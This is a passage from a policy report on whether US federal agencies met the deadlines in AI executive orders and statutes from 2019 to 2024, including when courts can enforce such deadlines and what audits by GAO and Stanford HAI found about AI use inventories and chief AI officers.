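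The same limit would apply to AI directives. A judge could order NIST to publish an overdue guide to testing models if a statute required one, but couldn't order it to include tests for particular dangers. Someone who thought the guide was too weak would have to bring a separate legal challenge, and might not be able to if the guide was voluntary.

### Why late action is still valid

An agency that misses a deadline usually keeps its power to act. In *Brock v. Pierce County* (1986), the Labor Department missed a 120-day deadline for deciding whether a county had misused federal grant money, and the county argued that the department could no longer recover it. The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the public should not suffer because officials were slow, and held that courts should not assume Congress meant an agency to lose its authority unless Congress clearly provided for that.

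Gersen and O'Connell think it is more natural to read a deadline the opposite way, so that an agency loses its power to act once the date passes. Their reason is that an agency acting late violates the law that authorized it to act. Wu points out that this would be a strange way to make an agency hurry, like telling someone who had put off an unwelcome task that they no longer had to do it.

This means a company can't overturn an AI safety rule merely by showing that it came out two years late. The agency also faces few consequences for lateness unless somebody sues or Congress attached a specific penalty to the deadline.

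### Do agencies meet the dates that courts set?

Agencies met nearly 80 percent of the court-set deadlines in Atherley's data, but more than 500 of the roughly 600 deadlines applied to EPA and the Interior Department. Atherley gives separate figures for each office that had at least ten of these deadlines.

| Office | Court-set deadlines | Met |
|---|---|---|
| Fish and Wildlife Service (Interior) | 244 | 81% |
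| EPA, air and radiation | 179 | 90% |
| EPA, water | 67 | 87% |
| EPA, solid waste and emergencies | 31 | 94% |
| National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (Commerce) | 26 | 46% |
| Energy Department, energy efficiency | 13 | 92% |

Part of the advantage of court-set deadlines comes from which agencies get sued. EPA and Interior were already the best of the ten busiest agencies at meeting statutory deadlines, at 64.5 and 63 percent. The gap between their rates for court-set and statutory deadlines is therefore about 25 percentage points at EPA and 18 at Interior, compared with over 30 across the government.

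Agencies with little experience of court deadlines may do much worse. The six offices in the table met about 469 of their 560 deadlines. If the overall rate was just under 80 percent, the remaining agencies met at most about a quarter of theirs, and perhaps almost none. They had fewer than 40 deadlines between them, too few to show much about any one agency. Still, their low rate makes it less likely that an agency that seldom deals with court deadlines, such as NIST, would meet 80 percent of them. Atherley suggests that EPA and Interior may do well partly because they have dealt with the courts over the same few laws for years.

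Court-set dates are also easier to meet because the agency often helps to choose them. In 1993 a union and Public Citizen asked the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit workers' exposure to hexavalent chromium, an industrial chemical that is dangerous to inhale. Congress had set no date for a rule. The petitioners sued over the delay in 1997 and lost, then sued again in 2002 and won. The court gave the two sides 60 days to agree on a timetable. If they could not, an outside panel would settle it. They agreed that OSHA would propose a rule by October 2004 and issue a final one by late February 2006, and OSHA met both dates.

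The chromium case counts as two deadlines met, and the suit clearly worked, since OSHA had done little for most of a decade and then finished in about three years. But the final rule came more than 12 years after the petition. The 80 percent figure measures only whether agencies met the courts' dates, not how long people waited for an order or how many never got one because they lost or could not afford to sue.

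### Do plaintiffs end up setting the agency's priorities?

The main objection to deadline suits is that they let whoever can afford a lawyer decide what an agency works on. This has happened to some extent with endangered species. According to Mastrodimos, GAO counted 141 deadline suits between 2005 and 2015, covering 1,441 species, or about ten per suit. One group, WildEarth Guardians, sued the Fish and Wildlife Service so often that the agency settled and worked out with the group which species to consider and when.

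Atherley considers that settlement an excellent example of a deadline working, because Congress had in effect given outside groups a way to supervise the agency. But the agency's staff believed, with some reason, that defining critical habitat added little protection for a species already on the endangered list, which is why the agency put the minnow's habitat in the lowest tier. The judges in the minnow case disagreed, but their main point was that Congress had already made the choice.

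The problem gets worse as suits accumulate. In 2018 plaintiffs asked a judge in Washington to order the EPA to issue nine more overdue rules, but the agency could not work on them because its staff were busy with the rules that courts had ordered in 2017, according to Sylvester. The plaintiffs who sued first had taken up most of the agency's capacity, and nothing suggests that the rules they sought were the most important.

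Sylvester replies that an agency's discretion begins only where Congress's instructions end, so enforcing a deadline takes away no discretion the agency had. This argument is strong when a single agency neglects a single duty. It is weaker when Congress has set more deadlines than it has funded. Some duties must then be neglected, and if courts enforce every deadline on request, plaintiffs decide which ones. The legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argue that missing a truly impossible deadline may not be unlawful, much as impossibility can excuse a party to a contract.

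### Which AI deadlines could a court enforce?

Courts can't realistically enforce the deadlines in executive orders. The orders carry a standard disclaimer that they create no enforceable rights, and the president is not an "agency" under the Administrative Procedure Act. Mastrodimos notes that people very rarely sue over such deadlines. Almost all the deadlines in the 2023 AI order therefore can't be enforced through a suit, and the same is probably true of those in OMB memoranda that only carry out an order.

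Most courts will enforce a deadline that an agency writes into its own regulation, reasoning that agencies must follow their own rules. Mastrodimos found only a handful of such suits and doubts that Supreme Court precedent supports this reasoning. Still, if Commerce issued a rule on testing AI models and promised in it to answer each company's submission within 60 days, a company that had heard nothing by day 61 would have a plausible case. This would be true even if the rule stemmed from an unenforceable executive order.

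Courts also generally can't compel an agency to send a late report to Congress, even when a statute sets the date. A report changes nobody's legal rights and doesn't fit well among the actions listed in the Administrative Procedure Act (rules, orders, licenses, sanctions and relief). Congress has to press for its reports through letters, hearings and the budget. Members of Congress generally can't sue over a missed deadline, so Atherley proposes an independent body that could sue on Congress's behalf.

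The remaining statutes require something other than a report. The AI in Government Act of 2020, for example, required both a memorandum on AI purchasing and bias and a job category for AI workers. Each task has a deadline and a definite product that sets policy for other agencies. A judge would probably accept them as discrete actions that the law requires.

The difficulty would be finding a plaintiff. Someone wrongly denied a benefit by a biased federal AI system has a real injury, but would have to show that the missing memorandum would have changed that system. The missing job category is easier to link to an injury, since a person looking for federal AI work could argue that its absence kept them from applying. A suit over a voluntary safety guideline would be hardest. AI developers could ignore the guideline even if a judge ordered NIST to publish it, so the plaintiff could not easily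 show that the order would make anyone safer.

Suits to enforce a duty to publish information are more promising, because people who wanted to read it can claim a loss. In the nearest parallel, the Lawfare Institute, which publishes a website on law and national security, sued the State Department for failing to post international agreements within a 120-day statutory deadline. The department asked the court to dismiss the case. According to the legal site Law.co, the issues included whether a media organization has standing to sue over missing public documents, whether a failure to post them counts as final agency action, and whether the Paperwork Reduction Act bars such suits. A journalist who sued over a missing list of an agency's AI uses would face much the same questions, provided that a statute, and not just an order, required the list.

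Binding safety rules would be the most valuable to enforce. CIRCIA, the law on reporting cyber incidents, shows how enforcement might work for a similar law on AI accidents. Its final rule is overdue, so the agency has clearly missed a definite duty. A company that suffered an attack might argue that earlier reports from other victims would have warned it, though that would be hard to prove. The companies the rule will regulate have an obvious stake, but many are probably happy to wait. The rule was already under White House review by October 2026, so a judge balancing the TRAC factors would have little reason to step in.

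AI developers would find it much easier to sue over late decisions on their own models. If Congress required the government to decide within a fixed period whether a company may release a new model, a late decision would cost the company money and clearly give it standing. Deadline suits under such a law would mostly push the government to approve or reject models faster. A developer in the Ninth Circuit might well win an order, but the D.C. Circuit could refuse one, as it did in Barr, if the government was late with everyone's models.

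## What became of the first federal AI mandates, 2019 to 2022?

The first federal AI mandates came from three directives that outsiders could rarely, if ever, enforce in court. In February 2019, President Trump signed Executive Order 13859, on American leadership in AI, which covered research funding, access to government data, technical standards and how agencies regulate private companies' AI. In December 2020, Trump signed Executive Order 13960, on the government's own use of AI, and Congress passed the AI in Government Act to help agencies buy AI and hire people who understand it.

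In October and November 2022, Lawrence and colleagues checked every instruction in the three texts against public sources. They excluded one that was not yet due, which left 45. They counted an instruction as carried out even if the product was late.

| Directive | Tasks | Done | Could not be confirmed | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 13859 (2019) | 23 | 9 (39%) | 13 (57%) | 1 (4%) |
| Order 13960 (2020) | 16 | 2 (13%) | 12 (75%) | 2 (13%) |
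| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 (17%) | 1 (17%) | 4 (67%) |
| Total | 45 | 12 (27%) | 26 (58%) | 7 (16%) |

These counts come from the study's appendix because its main text has two errors. The labels on two columns of its summary table appear to be reversed, which makes the act look like the best implemented of the three when it was the worst implemented. Lawrence and colleagues also write that agencies had done "11 of 45" tasks, or roughly 27 percent, but 27 percent of 45 is about 12.

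Agencies completed 84 percent of the tasks if they quietly did everything in the large middle column, and 27 percent if they did none of it. Some of the tasks in that column would leave no public trace even if agencies did them. For example, the 2019 order told agencies to describe their plans for AI fellowships to a White House committee every year, but nobody had to publish those descriptions.

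Auditors can see records that the public can't, and they found little compliance missing from the public record. GAO's *Agencies Have Begun Implementation but Need to Complete Key Requirements* (2023) examined 23 large civilian agencies a year later. Ten had met all the AI requirements specific to them, 12 had met some, and one was exempt. GAO checked a different and shorter list of tasks, so its results can't be used to fill in the middle column, but they make a figure near 84 percent hard to believe.

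Many of the 12 finished tasks were also late. A report to the president on using cloud computing for AI research came out about 16 months late, and a notice asking the public how to improve access to government data was about two months late. NIST's plan for AI technical standards, published in August 2019, was one of the more timely documents.

### Did the deadlines help?

Agencies completed tasks with deadlines only modestly more often than other tasks in the two orders. By the appendix's counts, they had verifiably done 7 of the 22 tasks with a deadline (32 percent) and 4 of the 17 without one (24 percent). The gap nearly disappears when the act is included, because agencies missed all four of its deadlines and did one of its two other tasks. The combined totals are 7 of 26 tasks with a deadline (27 percent) and 5 of 19 without one (26 percent).

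There are so few tasks that two or three could shift the comparison in either direction. But having a deadline did make failure visible, since all seven tasks that agencies had clearly missed had one.

### The plans for regulating private AI

Under the early mandate closest to AI safety, agencies had to work out what power they had over private companies' AI. The 2019 order gave OMB 180 days, until August 2019, to tell agencies how to approach regulating AI. OMB published a draft in January 2020 and the final memorandum in November 2020. Lawrence and colleagues put the delay at about 16 months, though it was closer to 15.

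Agencies with regulatory powers then had until May 2021 to post a plan on their websites. Each plan had to list the laws that let the agency regulate AI, the information about AI it collected from companies, and any rules it was considering. Together, the plans would have shown which agencies could regulate AI developers and where the law had gaps.

Only 5 of the 41 agencies that Lawrence and colleagues checked had posted a plan by November 2022, 18 months after the deadline. The Energy Department had written "None" in every section. EPA, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the foreign aid agency USAID named no law that let them regulate AI and no planned rule. The Department of Health and Human Services posted the one substantial plan, which listed 11 relevant statutes, 32 collections of AI-related information and four planned regulatory actions. The Transportation Department, which regulates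 aircraft and cars, had not posted a plan.

The figure of 41 is an estimate, because the White House never published a list of the agencies that had to write a plan. Lawrence and colleagues asked a member of the responsible committee and got no answer. In 2023 GAO recommended that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy send agencies such a list. The office disagreed, and by July 2024 GAO had heard of no progress.

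The departments of Agriculture, Homeland Security and the Interior told GAO that they would finish their overdue plans by December 2024. None of them had satisfied GAO by July 2025, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). The Transportation Department had satisfied GAO by then, about four years after the original deadline.

### The lists of AI uses

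The 2020 order directed agencies to publish an inventory of the ways they use AI. The federal Chief Information Officers Council issued instructions in the fall of 2021 and set a deadline of March 2022. Eight months after the deadline, most agencies had posted nothing. The exact number depends on which agencies should be counted and whether a department's inventory also covers its bureaus.

| Agencies counted | No inventory, bureaus counted separately | No inventory, bureaus counted with their department |
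|---|---|---|
| All that the order might cover | 168 of 220 (76%) | 61 of 78 (78%) |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 78 of 125 (62%) | 21 of 37 (57%) |
| Those already known to use AI | 23 of 49 (47%) | 11 of 23 (48%) |

An agency that used no AI might reasonably have thought it had nothing to post, and the instructions did not say otherwise. The last row avoids this problem by covering only large agencies where an earlier study for ACUS had already found AI in 2019. Nearly half of those agencies had not reported it.

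The inventories that did appear had obvious gaps. Customs and Border Protection has a public website about its facial recognition system for travelers, but its parent department's inventory left the system out. The Department of Housing and Urban Development said it had no relevant uses, although the ACUS study had found some. The Energy Department listed 45 uses from three offices, while a different office of the department had claimed more than 60 AI projects two years earlier.

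GAO found similar problems when it reviewed 23 agencies. Twenty of them reported about 1,200 current and planned AI uses for fiscal year 2022, but only five gave complete information about each use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided were not AI.

### Why agencies fell short

Lawrence and colleagues first blame a lack of capacity, saying that agencies had too few technical staff and few leaders who treated AI as a priority. They cite an estimate that 60 percent of new PhDs in machine learning went into industry in 2020 and less than 2 percent into government. Their explanation fits the broader evidence that understaffed agencies finish less of what they start, but they did not measure staffing at any agency. They inferred weak capacity from poor results, which could have other causes.

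Public attention seems to have mattered too. The study's first version, Stanford HAI's *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy*, appeared in December 2022. By the following summer, at least eight agencies, including the Treasury and the Education Department, had posted an inventory or an explanation. Since they did so within months of public criticism, a shortage of experts was probably not the only thing that had stopped them. Pressure from the White House may also have helped, since all but one of the agencies that Lawrence and colleagues knew to have posted an inventory after the first version are subject to a 1990 law that gives OMB more authority over their finances.

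Vague instructions made the work harder. Neither order listed the agencies it covered. The definition of AI included any artificial system that learns from data, but the 2020 order exempted AI research and AI inside "common commercial products" without clearly defining either exemption. As a result, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration listed 36 scientific uses, while Customs and Border Protection omitted its face scanner. An agency in doubt could do the extra work or decide, with nobody checking, that the order did not apply.

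Another possible explanation is that agencies expected the 2020 order to lapse, since Trump signed it a month after losing the election. But President Biden left both orders in place, and GAO still listed them among agencies' current requirements in July 2025.

Lawrence and colleagues concede that agencies may miss deadlines just as often in other fields, and the Dodd-Frank and highway safety records suggest that they do. But the early AI tasks were mostly memos, plans and lists, which agencies usually finish more readily than rules.

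### What happened to the act's four overdue products

The four tasks with deadlines in the AI in Government Act are the best test of whether agencies that miss a deadline finish the work late or never finish it, because the tasks are few, clearly defined and required by law.

| Product | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for Congress on creating an AI job category (OPM) | May 2021 | No public trace |
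| Memo on buying and using AI (OMB) | October 2021 | Issued March 28, 2024 |
| Agencies' plans for following that memo | April 2022 | Impossible until the memo existed |
| AI job category and estimate of AI staff (OPM) | July 2022 | Estimate made by April 2024; a job title in place of the category |

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) may have sent its plan to Congress privately. But OPM left the plan out of its 2024 list of duties under the act, and GAO did not ask for it in its recommendations to OPM.

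OMB's memo came out nearly two and a half years late. It appeared five months after Biden's October 2023 order, which gave OMB new deadlines for AI guidance. A date set by a president who wanted the memo seems to have worked better than one set by Congress, although ChatGPT had also made AI a far more prominent subject by then. The Trump administration replaced the memo about a year later, on April 3, 2025, along with a September 2024 memo on buying AI. The act requires regular updates, and GAO says the next is due in April 2027.

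The third product shows how one late task can hold up dozens of others. Agencies could not plan how to follow OMB's memo until OMB wrote it, so their plans were almost two years late when the memo came out. OMB also owed agencies a template for these plans, which it had not supplied by May 2024. Stanford HAI (2025) later examined how agencies complied with the 2024 memo.

OPM did part of its work but argued that it had done all of it. In July 2023 it published a list of 57 skills that AI staff might need. *The Artificial Intelligence Classification Policy and Talent Acquisition Guidance* (Hinton, 2024), a memo from a senior OPM official, reports that OPM also estimated the number of AI staff at each agency and forecast how many they would need. OPM did not create an AI job category. Agencies may instead add "Artificial Intelligence" in brackets to an existing job title, so a computer scientist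 who mostly works on AI becomes a "Computer Scientist (Artificial Intelligence)".

OPM's reason for not creating a separate job category was that AI work is spread across many occupations, from data analysis to software engineering. That is true, and a single category might have fitted some of those people badly, but it would have made the AI workforce easy to count. Under OPM's guidance, a job counts as AI work if AI takes up at least a quarter of the employee's time, but the title in brackets is for people who do it most of the time. Counting titles would therefore miss many of the people doing the work.

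GAO did not accept the title as a substitute. The act required a new category or an improved version of an existing one, and in May 2024 GAO found that OPM had produced neither. In April 2026 OPM rewrote its standard for information technology jobs (Kupor, 2026, *Issuance of the Competency Based Position Classification Standard*). The new standard applies to that one existing category and does not create one for AI. If it covers the AI jobs in that field, though, OPM could argue that it is the improvement the act allowed.

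By July 2025, agencies had carried out only four of the 35 recommendations in GAO's 2023 audit. Two of the four concerned programs that lend staff between agencies, and one concerned the Transportation Department's plan. The fourth asked OMB to publish a roadmap of its planned AI guidance, which the 2020 order had required. GAO decided that Biden's 2023 order, which listed tasks and dates for OMB, was the roadmap, and marked the recommendation as implemented in July 2024. Trump revoked that order six months later. The other 31 were still open, including those on the template and the job category and all 15 that asked agencies to fix their inventories.

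### How complete are the inventories now?

Congress made the inventories a legal requirement in December 2022, and agencies now report far more than they did. OMB published the latest set, for 2025, on April 14, 2026, and it lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, including 1,818 in operation or on trial, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026).

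The number of AI uses that agencies reported grew by nearly 70 percent from 2024 to 2025, according to FedScoop. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105 percent, but that is too high because it uses an early 2024 count of 1,757 instead of the final count of 2,133.

Even that rate reflects both new uses of AI and better reporting of old ones. The consolidated list for 2023 had about 700 uses, fewer than the 1,200 GAO counted for 2022, though agencies were surely not using less AI. Early inventories were also delayed and contained errors, FedScoop reports, but they improved in 2024 after the Biden administration reworked the process. Some of the growth is clearly real. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) found that uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282 in a year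 at 11 agencies.

Many more agencies now produce AI inventories. In November 2022, only 17 of 78 departments and independent agencies had posted one, while 56 submitted one for 2025. The two groups are not identical. The 2020 order exempted independent regulators, but the Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* now lists its uses for 2024 and 2025. The U.S. International Trade Commission, which had no inventory in 2022, posted one in January 2026 that listed only commercial products such as Microsoft's Copilot. Brookings counts 41 agencies for 2025 instead of 56, perhaps because it left out agencies like the commission that had no individual uses to describe.

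It is harder to tell how much each agency leaves out. The inventories exclude the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, where some of the most dangerous uses would be. They also omit AI used by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Agencies write their own entries, and Brookings found that some offices were unsure what to report or in how much detail. Some entries have no permanent identifier, so when a system disappears from the next year's list, an outsider can't always tell whether the agency shut it down or forgot to list it. Agencies marked about 9 percent of the uses in the latest inventory as retired, which helps, but they may forget to mark others.

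The Small Business Administration published no AI inventory from 2021 through 2024, and its first became public in March 2026, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Lawrence and colleagues recorded some response from the agency in 2023, probably a statement that it had nothing to report, but still marked it as non-compliant, citing coverage of its use of AI to process pandemic loans. When GAO criticized the agency in May 2026, publishing an inventory had been a legal requirement for more than three years. The new inventory lists seven uses, which agency officials described as "not close to full implementation".

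## Did agencies meet the deadlines of the 2023 AI order?

The White House claimed that agencies met every first-year deadline in President Biden's AI order. They probably met most of them, but a few tasks were clearly late, and outsiders could confirm only 71 percent of the tasks due in the first six months. Nobody seems to have made a similar count for later tasks. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the last few tasks were due.

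### How the order spread out the work

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and gave more than 50 federal bodies the lead on at least one of its 150 requirements. Offices within the Executive Office of the President led 25, with OMB responsible for about half of those, and the Commerce Department led 24. Another 13 applied to all agencies or to broad groups, such as every agency that funds life-sciences research. Stanford HAI found that the government's own hiring of AI staff was the subject with the most requirements, at 21. Safety testing, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats together had 23.

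The table shows when the 108 dated tasks were due. The figures for the whole order are calculated from Stanford HAI's published counts and percentages, and those for the safety section come from its line-by-line tracker.

| Due | All dated tasks | Dated tasks in the safety section |
|---|---|---|
| Within 90 days (by January 28, 2024) | 21 | 4 |
| 91 to 180 days (by April 27, 2024) | 48 | 8 |
| 181 to 365 days (by October 29, 2024) | about 32 | 11 |
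| Later | about 7 | 4 |
| Total | 108 | 27 |

Agencies faced the most deadlines, 48, in the three months before April 27, 2024. Nine of the 11 safety tasks in the third row were due by July 26, 270 days after the order.

Most of the latest deadlines were for tasks that depended on earlier ones. For example, the Commerce Department had 240 days to send the White House a report on ways to label and detect AI-generated content, and then 180 days to write guidance on the subject. OMB had another 180 days after that to tell agencies how to label their own content. If both agencies used all their time, OMB would finish on June 21, 2025, 600 days after Biden signed the order and five months into the next presidential term.

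### What the White House claimed

The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) reported that agencies had finished every 90-day task by January 29, 2024. In April, its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024) said agencies had also finished the tasks due at 120, 150 and 180 days, all on time. In June, a spokesperson told Axios that the administration had hit every deadline so far at "record speed" (*White House hits latest AI EO deadlines*, 2024). In July, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) made the same claim about the 270-day tasks.

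According to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024), by the order's first anniversary agencies had completed "on schedule each action" due in the past year, "more than one hundred in all". That total is consistent with Stanford HAI's figures, which include about 101 tasks with deadlines in the first year.

These claims came from the agencies. In January, April and July, the White House announced that agencies had "reported" finishing their tasks, but did not say whether anyone had checked.

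### What Stanford could confirm

Stanford HAI's *Transparency of AI EO Implementation* (2024) is the first outside check. It marks a task as implemented only if the researchers found enough public evidence apart from the White House fact sheet, such as an agency announcement or independent reporting. It marks a task as in progress if the agency had done only part of it, if the researchers couldn't tell how much was done, or if the task required continuing work.

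Of the 21 tasks due within 90 days, they rated 11 as implemented and eight as in progress, and found no conclusive evidence for the other two. They counted the tasks in progress as successes, for a success rate of 90 percent. That is too generous as a measure of punctuality, because a task that is only partly done on its due date is late. Counting only the implemented tasks gives 52 percent, which is too harsh because some of the eight were in progress only because the work was meant to continue, such as keeping enough visa appointments available for AI experts.

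By day 180, the share of tasks confirmed complete had risen to 71 percent (49 of 69), according to Stanford HAI. If the 11 tasks confirmed in the first round still counted, agencies had verifiably completed at most 38 of the 48 newer tasks, or 79 percent. That is an improvement on the first round, although the two rounds contained different kinds of work.

The safety section did worse than the order as a whole on this measure. Twelve of its tasks were due by the 180-day mark, and Stanford HAI's tracker rates seven as implemented and five as in progress. Some of the five were probably rated that way because agencies kept their work secret. One of the five required agencies to assess how AI might endanger critical infrastructure such as the power grid. The White House announced that nine agencies had sent their assessments to the Department of Homeland Security, but by the end of May 2024 the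 tracker's researchers had found a public summary only from the Energy Department. Publishing the rest could have helped attackers, so the section's low score isn't good evidence that agencies failed.

The order contained ten immigration tasks due within 180 days, and the researchers found no evidence that agencies had done five of them. Secrecy can't explain the missing evidence, but three of the five told the State Department only to "consider" something, such as a new rule on visa renewals, which it could do without leaving any public trace. White House announcements didn't specifically mention three of the five, so the only evidence that those three were done was the White House's claim that agencies had finished all the tasks.

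The researchers were lenient in places. The order told the Labor Department to publish principles for employers that covered, among other things, the risk that AI would displace workers. The tracker lists this as implemented because the department published answers to frequently asked questions for federal contractors, though the researchers note that the answers didn't mention job displacement. They also counted tasks completed late as implemented.

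They last updated the tracker in June 2024, so there is no similar score for the 270-day tasks. The best substitute is reporting by the news site FedScoop. In July 2024, FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments* identified three products that the White House had marked as complete but that the public couldn't see:

- A memorandum on AI and national security had gone to the president.
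- A report on AI models that anyone can download had gone to the White House, and officials expected to publish it the following week.
- Guidelines on the security risks of releasing government data did not appear to be available anywhere, and the council responsible for them did not immediately answer a request for a copy.

Agencies apparently completed the first two tasks on time, because the order required them only to submit those documents to the president. Outsiders had no way to check the third.

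### What the government's own auditors found

GAO could see internal documents, unlike Stanford's researchers. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) examined 13 of the order's requirements and found that agencies had fully implemented all of them.

But those 13 tasks were not a representative sample. GAO chose tasks that were due by the end of March 2024, affected AI management or hiring across the government, and had clear deliverables. The last condition excluded many of the tasks that would have been hardest to score, although two of the 13 only required officials to "consider" something. All 13 were assigned to a small group of central offices, including OMB, OPM and the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing. None came from the order's safety section, so GAO's result is weak evidence about the tasks there.

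GAO also counted late work as implemented. GSA had until January 2024 to issue a framework for prioritizing new technologies, including AI tools, in the government's security reviews of cloud services. It issued the final version on June 27, 2024, about five months late, and GAO rated the task fully implemented. The White House had announced in January that every 90-day task was complete. GSA may have had a draft by then, but its task was to issue the framework.

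### Chief AI officers and compliance plans

The largest test of how ordinary agencies responded came from a memo the order told OMB to write. OMB issued it on March 28, 2024, on its 150-day deadline. The memo gave agencies 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer and 180 days to publish either a plan for following its rules or a statement that they did not use AI.

In January 2025, Stanford HAI published the results of a search of 266 agencies' public records, which ran up to October 20, 2024.

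| Agencies | Publicly named a chief AI officer | Published a plan or statement | Published it on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 24 agencies under the 1990 financial management law | 24 | 24 | 19 |
| 11 other agencies with at least 1,000 staff | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| All 266 agencies searched | 80 | 55 | not given |

Among the 35 large agencies, 22 (63 percent) published their appointee's name on time, and 30 (86 percent) had done so within about a month of the deadline. The rate for all 266 agencies is much lower, but an agency that published no name may still have appointed someone.

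The appointments were often a quick way to comply. Of the 80 named officers, 89 percent already had another senior job, such as chief information officer, and only one came from outside the government. Officials told the researchers that combining the roles was practical given the tight deadlines and limited budgets. About 65 percent of agencies had not specifically requested AI funding in their 2025 budgets.

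The plans also varied a lot. Of the 42 agencies that published a full plan, 25 reported writing internal guidance on generative AI. Only 14 mentioned safeguards and oversight, and nine explained how those safeguards worked. FedScoop's *Stanford report* quotes the researchers' warning that rapid reporting deadlines risked "fueling a culture of compliance theater". That concern came from interviews with officials, so it is weaker evidence than the counts, but the lack of detail in many plans is consistent with it.

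### What was late or unfinished when Trump revoked the order

Trump revoked the order through Executive Order 14148 on his first day back in office, according to GAO. That was 448 days after Biden signed it. The table lists the clearest cases of late or unfinished work and some tasks that nobody outside the government seems to have checked. It is probably incomplete because nobody has published a full list of completion dates.

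| Task | Due | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Request for public comments on jobs with too few workers (Labor) | December 14, 2023 | Posted online December 15, published in the Federal Register December 21 |
| Framework for security checks on new cloud tools (GSA) | January 2024 | Issued June 27, 2024 |
| Complete a pilot that uses AI to find software flaws (Defense) | April 27, 2024 | "Made progress" by April 29, findings reported by July 26 |
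| Require grantees to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen orders (research funders) | October 26, 2024 | To start in 2025 |
| Steps toward making AI guidelines for critical infrastructure mandatory (White House) | December 22, 2024 | Not checked |
| Guidance on detecting AI-generated content (Commerce) | December 23, 2024, at the latest | Not checked |
| Security reviews of government data (all agencies) | January 22, 2025, at the latest | Order revoked two days earlier |
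| Four new AI research institutes (National Science Foundation) | April 22, 2025 | Two established by October 2024 |
| Guidance on labeling the government's own content (OMB) | June 21, 2025, at the latest | Order revoked five months earlier |

The White House's own statements undermine its claim of a perfect record. Biden gave the Defense Department 180 days to complete its pilot. In April the White House claimed that agencies had completed every 180-day task, but in the same announcement it reported that the department had only "made progress" on the pilot. The White House also promised at first that the rule on synthetic DNA would apply 180 days after the screening framework came out, which meant October 2024, but later gave the start date as 2025. Agencies may have adopted the requirement in October and postponed its start date, but it still took effect later than planned.

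One of the order's most important safety tasks is also hard to score as simply done or not done. The Commerce Department had 90 days to start requiring developers of the most powerful models to provide ongoing reports on their training plans and safety test results. In January 2024, the commerce secretary announced a mandatory survey under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government demand information from industry, and the White House counted the task as done. Companies did report test results, according to the White House, but the department did not propose a rule requiring quarterly reports until September, and the rule was still only a proposal at the end of October. One could fairly call the task finished on time, because companies had to report, or unfinished, because no permanent reporting rule was in place.

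In October 2024, Axios' *AI executive order hits 1-year mark* predicted that agencies would have carried out most of the order before a new president took office. That was probably right for the tasks with deadlines. The order's revocation ended the remaining duties, including those without deadlines, such as regularly updating the technical threshold that determined which models developers had to report.

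### Why the record was so much better than before

Agencies did much better than under the earlier AI mandates. The same Stanford group had confirmed completion of only 7 of the 26 tasks with deadlines in those mandates (27 percent), even after allowing agencies extra months or years to finish. Several explanations for the improvement are plausible, but the evidence can distinguish between only some of them.

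Self-reporting can't explain most of the improvement. It probably accounts for much of the gap between the White House's 100 percent and Stanford's 71 percent, but Stanford's figure excludes tasks for which the only evidence was the White House's own statement. Better publicity could have raised the 71 percent, because agencies that announce more of their work are easier to check. NIST, for example, set up a web page with its tasks, deadlines and news. But GAO's 2023 audit suggests that the earlier problem was not just poor publicity.

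The design of the order's tasks almost certainly helped agencies meet its deadlines. Stanford HAI credits the order with clearer definitions, responsibilities and timelines than its predecessors. Agencies probably also met some deadlines because the drafters seem to have included work that was already well advanced. The National Science Foundation funded a research program with an AI focus two months early. The Commerce Department proposed a rule on checking the identity of foreign cloud customers three months early, in the same document as another rule that was due in January.

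Comparing tasks under the 2023 order with each other is more informative than comparing the order with earlier ones, because the tasks had the same president and much the same publicity. Central offices completed all 13 tasks GAO checked, at least one late. Large agencies published 63 percent of their compliance plans on time, and only 30 percent of all agencies publicly named a chief AI officer. So White House attention alone did not produce uniform results, and it mattered which agencies had to do the work and how many. This comparison is also imperfect, because smaller agencies had fewer staff and the White House may have watched them less closely.

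**White House tracking** probably helped too. The order created a White House AI Council of senior officials, and the deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, convened it the day after the 90-day deadline. Agencies knew the White House would publish a list of finished work at each main deadline. Under the 2019 order, it had never even published a list of the agencies that had to write plans.

Public attention rose at the same time. ChatGPT had made AI a prominent political issue, Congress had held hearings on agencies' earlier failures, and Stanford's researchers were checking the order line by line. Outside criticism seemed to have already prompted several agencies to post overdue AI inventories in 2023. But there is no way to tell how much of the later improvement came from outside scrutiny and how much from the White House, because the White House was responding to the same scrutiny.

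New staff may have helped agencies meet the order's deadlines, though perhaps not much with the first ones. The government had hired more than 150 AI specialists under the order by April 2024 and more than 250 by October. Most arrived after the first round of tasks, and some worked on using AI instead of writing the order's reports and guidelines.

The timing of the deadlines may have mattered as much as any of these factors. Nearly all of the order's dated tasks came due while Biden was still president. Many of the earlier mandates' deadlines, including those for the plans on regulating AI and the AI inventories, fell after Trump had left office, so the officials responsible for enforcing them had not asked for the work. Trump revoked the 2023 order before the few tasks due after January 20, 2025 could show whether agencies would meet Biden's deadlines under a president who did not want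 the work.

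## Did the documents produced under the 2023 order improve safety?

Agencies probably met most of the first-year deadlines in Biden's AI order, but they could do that without making AI safer. The order's main safety measures were guidance for AI developers, a duty to report on the most powerful models, a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA, and tests by a new government institute. Only the tests clearly led a developer to fix something. The reporting duty and the DNA screening system, which were meant to be binding, stalled.

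| Product | Due | Issued | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
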